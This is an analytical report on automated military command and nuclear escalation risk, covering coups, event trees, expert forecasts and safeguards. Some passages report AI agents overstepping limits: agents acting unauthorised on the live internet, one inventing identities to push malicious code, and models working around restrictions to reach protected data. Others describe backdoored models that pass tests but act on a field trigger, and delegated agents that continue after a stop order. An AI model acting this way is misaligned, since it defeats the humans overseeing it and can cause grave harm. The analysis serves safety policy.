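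Automation removes these people from the bottom up. A pilot who once led other pilots may now lead several drones, which cannot have doubts about a mission. A drone mothership can then take over the pilot's job by turning an instruction such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" into separate attacks for a swarm. If armed forces automated each higher level in the same way, one person could eventually command a fully automated force. Torges stresses that the risk grows well before then, because it depends on how few people or computers control a decisive share of the force.

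Automation could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who must obey the plotter. Suppose a plotter needs 20 unit commanders to obey, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop the plot. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If automation reduces the number of commanders to three, it rises to 73%. If the plotter can send orders directly to the machines, nobody is left to refuse. Real officers watch what the others do, so their choices aren't independent, and one refusal may not be enough. But refusals can help defeat a coup. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

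A foreign hacker could exploit the same weakness by breaking into a computer that directs thousands of drones. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend, could also exploit it if it were high enough in the chain of command. Either could cause a strategic disaster by attacking another country or disarming the one whose forces it controlled. The disaster would be existential only if people could never regain control.

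### What nuclear safeguards could offer

Nuclear weapons also put overwhelming force under the control of a few people. Torges groups the safeguards nuclear states developed into three types.

- Integrity of command ensures that a force acts only on genuine orders. Nuclear forces authenticate launch orders with codes, and drones could similarly check a cryptographic signature before they accept a new mission.
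- Containment limits how much of the force any one commander, computer or software flaw can reach. A navy could give each squadron its own keys and avoid running the same program on every vessel.
- Soundness of command checks the order itself. Two authorities might have to approve a large operation, or people and machines lower down might refuse orders that were clearly illegal.

Torges expects commanders to support integrity and containment because both protect the commanders' own control. Soundness is harder to obtain because it limits the commander, who usually has to agree to it. American nuclear forces likewise have stronger checks on subordinates than on the person in command, since launch officers work in pairs but the president can order a strike alone.

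The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. They sit unused almost all the time, so an extra code or a second signature causes little delay. An army at war may give its drones thousands of orders a day, and each check slows it down. Containment, which requires separate software for each squadron, costs more and makes it harder for squadrons to fight together. A race makes these safeguards more necessary, but it also makes their drawbacks harder to accept.

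### What AI laboratories' agents did in 2026

Several cases in 2026 made the loss of control over AI systems seem less hypothetical. They involved agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, mentions an OpenAI agent that attacked an Australian government portal without being told to, and swarms of agents that tried to enter secured systems in the United States.

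Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes two further disclosures. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected it. When the institute noticed unusual data transfers, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Some of these cases happened in regular use, not in tests.

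The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were switched off. The institute found no resulting harm outside the test, and Anthropic described the effects of its own cases as minimal. Both disclosures show that a capable agent may go beyond its authority to finish a task, even if nobody has hacked it or told it to misbehave, but neither shows an agent that people could no longer stop.

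These cases have little relevance to most weapons. The software that steers a drone to a tank can't plan a break-in, and a test without safeguards can't be used to estimate how often a military system would exceed its orders. The cases are more relevant to cyber agents and planning software, which may use similar general-purpose models. The maintainer's rejection of the malicious code is also an example of the kind of independent refusal that Torges fears armed forces will lose.

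Responding within an hour was soon enough to contain a test, but a missile attack could be over by then. In an example from Eurasia Review, an operator withdraws a military logistics system's permission to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the change, but another agent that the system had given part of the work keeps changing deliveries. A stop button is useful only if it reaches every program acting on the original order, and does so in time.

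### The case that armed forces will keep control

Armed forces have good reasons to avoid such failures, because a weapon that ignores orders is useless to its commander and may kill the commander. According to The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, the Pentagon's standard requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by tests under realistic conditions. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed a declaration that commits them to safeguards such as the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot.

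An ordinary bug is unlikely to make a whole army of drones suddenly turn on its owner, because tests would probably reveal so large a fault and officers would keep the drones grounded until engineers had fixed it. Tests are less likely to reveal a fault that someone has deliberately hidden. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and changes its behaviour only when it meets a particular trigger in the field.

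Written rules also don't show how well armed forces follow them. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues that unproven claims about military AI have gone unchallenged because courts, legislatures and regulators lack the expertise to judge them. Outsiders can rarely see the test results, so they usually can't tell how much the tests prove. The laboratories' incidents are most relevant to cyber agents, which the Pentagon's directive doesn't cover.

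Strong reasons to keep control of automated weapons do not prevent a coup, because the plotter may be the person the weapons are supposed to obey. A drone that carried out a president's illegal order to arrest the legislature would still pass every reliability test. To prevent this, a country would have to decide who else must approve the domestic use of a large automated force, and build that requirement into the machines before anyone had a reason to remove it.

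## Estimating a chain of escalation and choosing where to break it

Safeguards such as a second approval in an automated force, longer tests, spare warning satellites and staffed hotlines cost money and take time. No government will pay for all of them, so governments need some idea of how much each would reduce the danger. An event tree can help. The analyst starts with an event, lists what could follow, and gives each step a conditional probability, meaning its chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened.

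### An event tree with invented numbers

Suppose nuclear-armed rivals have 20 incidents a year in which one side's forces fire on, ram or stray into the other's. Some incidents become crises between governments, some crises lead to fighting, and so on. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Chance, given the step before | Expected number a year | About once every |
|---|---|---|---|
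| Incident | | 20 | 18 days |
| Crisis | 5% | 1 | year |
| Fighting | 5% | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Nuclear use | 2% | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Large nuclear exchange | 20% | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |

The chance of a large exchange is 0.02% a year, or about 2% over a century if nothing changes. Any such estimate needs a time period. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long studied the risk of nuclear war, refuses to write about "the probability of nuclear war" because the phrase makes no sense without one.

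Halving any one of the figures halves the result, to 0.01% a year, whether a navy halves the number of incidents or diplomats halve the share of crises that lead to fighting. A government that cares only about the large exchange should therefore start with whichever link is easiest to weaken.

Breaking the chain at an early link has two other advantages. Halving the number of incidents also halves the number of crises and wars, whereas halving the chance that limited nuclear use grows into a large exchange does not reduce the number of wars. Progress on the early links is easier to measure. A fall from 20 incidents a year to 10 would be clear within a year or two. With one war every 20 years, nobody could tell whether a new policy had changed the share of wars that go nuclear.

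This tree leaves out false warnings, which need their own tree because they can lead to nuclear war without any incident at sea or on a border. The result also changes greatly if all four percentages are wrong in the same direction. If the true values are all half as large, the annual risk is 0.00125%, and if they are all twice as large, it is 0.32%, which is 256 times the lower figure.

### Links that weaken together

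A tense period could easily double all four percentages at once. Distrust makes an accident look deliberate, forces on alert have less time to check, and leaders are more afraid of looking weak. Doubling all four would raise the annual risk sixteenfold, from 0.02% to 0.32%.

Suppose that one year in ten is tense. The average annual risk is then 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.32% = 0.05%. An analyst who averaged each link's probability over the ten years would get 5.5%, 5.5%, 2.2% and 22%, and using these averages gives an annual risk of only 0.029%. Each average is correct, but this underestimates the risk by about 40% because the crises that reach fighting come disproportionately from tense years.

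| | Share that falls in tense years |
|---|---|
| Time | 10% |
| Crises | 18% |
| Fighting | 31% |
| Nuclear use | 47% |
| Large nuclear exchange | 64% |

Knowing which links become more likely together therefore matters more than knowing whether 4% or 5% of incidents become crises. Changing that 5% to 4% lowers the estimated risk by a fifth, while including one tense year in ten raises it by a factor of two and a half. A safeguard that halves the probability of one link in calm years but fails in tense ones cuts the average risk by 18%. One that halves it only in tense years cuts the average risk by 32%, although those years are a tenth of the total.

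Shared equipment can have the same effect as shared tension. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent. If half of each one's failures come from a common cause, such as damage to a network that carries both the hotline and the radar data, both will fail about 5% of the time. An AI model that planners, warning officers and diplomats all relied on would be another common cause.

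The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes risk analysis as a systematic accounting of how events depend on one another. It adds that questions about one component can be easier to answer than questions about the overall risk. For example, a government can test whether its nuclear communications work without knowing how likely a war is.

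### Published models of accidental nuclear war

Engineers also use fault trees, which start with the disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. RAND has drawn simple fault trees for three ways a misreading could lead to an American or Russian nuclear strike. It noted that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

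In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it mistook a false alarm for an attack. They used American false-alarm records from 1977 to 1983 and ran their model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median result was 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median was 0.3%.

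The 0.9% depends heavily on how the model handles missing data. No leader has launched missiles in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues first treat every launch probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then lower the estimate for each alarm that passed without a launch. After ten alarms, the average estimate would still be 1 in 12. That seems too high for leaders who have overwhelming reasons not to start a nuclear war by mistake. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but they also left out many possible failures, so they put more weight on the ranges than on any single value.

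Their model shows the effect of tension more clearly than the invented tree does. It assumes roughly one crisis every 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days. Crises therefore take up less than 0.2% of the time but account for about half of the average risk.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. It gives no estimate of the probability, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts, the officer Vasili Arkhipov stopped his commander from firing a nuclear torpedo, but by others the crew was never close to firing it. An analyst who counted this as a near miss would estimate a higher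 probability of nuclear war than one who did not.

### What forecasters expect

Most surveys of experts and forecasters give lower yearly figures than the false-alarm model's median, but their questions differ. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, report the largest of these surveys and list several earlier ones. They questioned both specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

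| Year and group | Question | Median | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 specialists | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
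| 2024, 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Averaging these answers would make no sense because they concern different events. Most of the experts surveyed in 2005 thought that if a nuclear attack happened, terrorists would carry it out, and a single terrorist bomb would count as a nuclear attack but would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people. No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years after that survey, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since it gave an 80% chance of no attack.

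Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change the 2045 forecast. The median expert said that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple the risk, from 5% to about 15%. In the invented tree, fighting leads to a large exchange only 0.4% of the time (2% × 20%). The experts' answers therefore suggest that the probabilities of the tree's late links are much too low, although part of the increase may arise because fighting would be evidence that the world had become more hostile.

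Other answers are less alarming. The median participant would not change the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, and would raise it only a little if nuclear and conventional forces became more entangled. Strategists who worry about submarine tracking may understand the problem better than these forecasters, but the result is a reason to be cautious about ranking it among the top risks.

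Forecasters disagree far more when they estimate each step separately. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) drew on workshops in 2024, where 36 experts considered hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The experts estimated the chance of moving between six thresholds, from the initial crisis through a nuclear alert to a nuclear attack on an American state, and could allow for a crisis that skipped some thresholds.

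In one scenario involving China, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for an all-out war would be about 11 seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. On average, participants gave a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow the path they thought most likely, yet as a group they chose at least five different paths for every scenario.

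Despite this, the workshops produced some advice on where to intervene. The organisers calculated how much cutting the probability of each step by 1% would reduce the chance of all-out war. In a simple chain, cutting any step would help equally. Here, cutting the late steps helped most, probably because a crisis can bypass an early step more easily than a late one. But participants struggled to suggest practical ways of making the late steps less likely. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends more work on keeping an opponent from putting its nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis. The participants' figures implied a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time such an alert began.

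### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

An estimate of 2% can describe a risk that people understand well or one they know almost nothing about. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that for AI catastrophes ignorance is a bigger problem than randomness, and that a single probability hides that ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank.

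Someone guessing from the visible sides would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so Lohn sets what he calls Belief at 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so he sets Plausibility at 4/6. The gap comes from the three unseen sides.

Lohn represents an expert's opinion with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The implied probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. For the tree's 2% chance that fighting leads to nuclear use, an analyst with records of thousands of such wars might write 0.02, 0.98 and 0, while an analyst with very little evidence might write 0.01, 0.49 and 0.5. Both imply a probability of 2%, but plausibility, which is the first number plus ignorance, is 2% for the first analyst and 51% for the second. A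 government advised by the second analyst has more reason to pay for research, and to prefer safeguards that would be worth having even if the 2% were badly wrong.

Lohn concedes that the method has problems. If two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20% and neither admits any ignorance, one standard rule for combining their views gives a Belief and a Plausibility of about 4%. Another rule treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. He also accepts that experts may be no better at quantifying their ignorance than at estimating a probability.

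Plausibility is a poor basis for ranking risks, because it can be high for almost anything that nobody has studied. Someone choosing between a hotline and a new radar still has to judge which would reduce the danger more. Lohn's simplest suggestion is probably his most useful, that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An analyst can ask both questions about each link in the chain. There are decades of records on the share of incidents that become crises, but none on the share of limited nuclear strikes that grow into a large exchange.

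### Matching safeguards to links

The table matches five kinds of safeguard to the links they could weaken.

| Safeguard | Link it mainly weakens | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, and limits on area and time | Number of incidents | Armed forces field more weapons |
| Incident agreements and hotlines | Incident to crisis, crisis to fighting | Nobody answers |
| Keeping nuclear and conventional systems apart | Fighting to nuclear use | Cost and secrecy |
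| Human control of nuclear launch | False warning or fighting to nuclear use | People trust a faulty display |
| Divided command | Failures that affect several links at once | Commanders find it too slow |

Better testing may not reduce incidents if a navy then deploys many more boats, just as more accurate targeting software can lead to more wrong strikes.

Forecasts can give a rough idea of value for money. Williams and colleagues asked forecasters about a secure network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis. The median expert thought that the network would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and that $500 million of funding would raise its chance of being built from 15% to 25%. If the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people is 5%, the funding would save about 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians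 give about 1,200 lives, at more than $400,000 each. Multiplying medians is crude, but even the higher cost compares well with what rich countries spend per life saved on road safety.

### Reducing the number of incidents

Testing removes faults that engineers can reproduce. Limiting where and how long a weapon operates also reduces the harm from faults they haven't found. A navy could program a patrol boat to hold its fire outside a set zone and to return to port unless an officer renews its mission every six hours. The zone's location matters more than its size, because incidents cluster where rival forces meet. Keeping armed boats out of the most contested tenth of a strait might prevent most of the incidents, but the navy most wants them there.

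The main international text on such precautions is the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which 47 states had endorsed by November 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz puts the number at sixty. The declaration isn't legally binding, and China and Russia have not joined, so it does little to prevent incidents between the most dangerous pairs of rivals. But a state can follow it without waiting for others, and reducing the number of faulty weapons on even one side makes incidents less frequent.

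The UN talks on autonomous weapons could in principle produce binding limits. A News reports that government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the review conference of November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year, and in October 163 states in a General Assembly committee called for negotiations. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

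The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate an instrument. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the outcome a minimal consensus among the convention's 128 parties. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia's objections to procedure had also forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report.

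The expert group can still recommend a binding protocol within its two years, but any one of the 128 states can block it. Some observers and former officers therefore want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster bombs took that route, and both treaties came into force without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect many civilians, but it would not bind the rivals in the event tree.

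The talks also focus on the laws of war, which mainly protect civilians and limit suffering. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would probably prevent some incidents. But an autonomous torpedo that reliably sinks warships could be lawful in wartime and still be among the weapons most likely to turn a stand-off into a war.

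### Stopping an incident from becoming a crisis

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, to give states a forum for sharing information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. He suggests that the United States and China could build it on their existing talks about incidents at sea.

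Such an agreement could settle in advance the questions that make an accident with an autonomous boat so hard to explain. The parties might agree to announce where armed uncrewed boats were operating, mark them clearly, and hand over specified records within a day of any shooting. Withholding those records would look more suspicious if a state had promised to share them. The agreement would not need to limit the software or verify what it does. That helps because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, there is not yet a method of checking an AI system that experts generally accept.

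Hotlines are useful only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may refuse to talk to show anger, so a hotline may fail in the tense periods when it is most needed. A line between duty officers with a narrow technical job might be more likely to stay in use than one between ministers, because using it would not look like a concession.

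In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. In the event tree, it could reduce the probability that an incident becomes a crisis more than most other measures, because it connects two of the main rivals. But a channel designed for a rogue commercial model would connect different offices from one designed for a shooting at sea. To help in an incident involving a patrol boat, it would have to reach the naval staff on both sides within minutes, and both would have to practise using it.

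### Keeping a war from going nuclear

A state can reduce entanglement on its own by launching separate warning satellites for its nuclear forces or by moving nuclear-armed launchers away from conventional ones. Both are expensive, and marking which systems are nuclear also helps an enemy target them. A no-strike list for known nuclear communications is cheaper. There is also a modest precedent for cooperation in the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any signs of interference with their missile-warning systems.

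Other measures give leaders more time. Barrett and colleagues modelled both countries keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so that missiles would take longer to arrive. The median risk of war by false alarm fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, or to 0.5% if only one country moved its submarines. Lowering each side's alert level half of the time also reduced the risk from 0.9% to 0.5%. The submarine measure works only if the other side believes the submarines are staying away, and a government is most likely to abandon either measure in a crisis.

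States can also review their own systems for ways a nuclear weapon could be launched by accident or mistake. Williams and colleagues call these failsafe reviews. The median expert thought they would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20% if all nuclear-armed states carried them out, and the median superforecaster said 10%. One advantage of these reviews is that states don't have to show their rivals anything.

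In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The statement has little immediate effect on the event tree, because neither country seems to have been planning to let a machine decide on a launch. It would matter more if it stopped one of them from letting a machine decide later, in a crisis or a losing war. It doesn't cover the warning software and decision support that shape what a leader believes before giving an order. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers similarly argues that attention to AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats.

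Requiring human control also doesn't determine how many people must agree to a launch. Williams and colleagues asked how ending the US president's power to order a launch alone would change the risk. The median expert expected it to cut the risk by 10% and the median superforecaster by 3%, but about one in eleven participants thought it would raise the risk by slowing the response to an attack or weakening deterrence.

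The agreements between the two largest nuclear powers are meanwhile getting weaker. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Without these checks, each side has to guess more about the other's forces, and its guesses are likely to be pessimistic in a crisis.

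### Divided command and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Divided command gives each squadron its own keys and software. In the event tree, it mainly reduces failures that happen together. If 30 patrol boats run five different programs, a faulty update reaches six boats instead of 30. But the navy then has to test five programs, and if it tests each one less thoroughly, small errors may become more common.

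A supplier can act as another check if its contract rules out certain uses. In early 2026, such limits led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon held that the armed forces, which answer to elected leaders, should decide how to use their tools within the law.

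In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label in a separate case.

A company that knows its model's weaknesses is well placed to say where it shouldn't be used, and a refusal before deployment could prevent incidents that officials would otherwise have to manage over a hotline. But a company's veto is a fragile safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor and the company can change its mind when it needs the money. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic. If Congress wants people to approve lethal attacks, it can require that by law, and the requirement would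 apply to every supplier and to weapons that contain no commercial AI.
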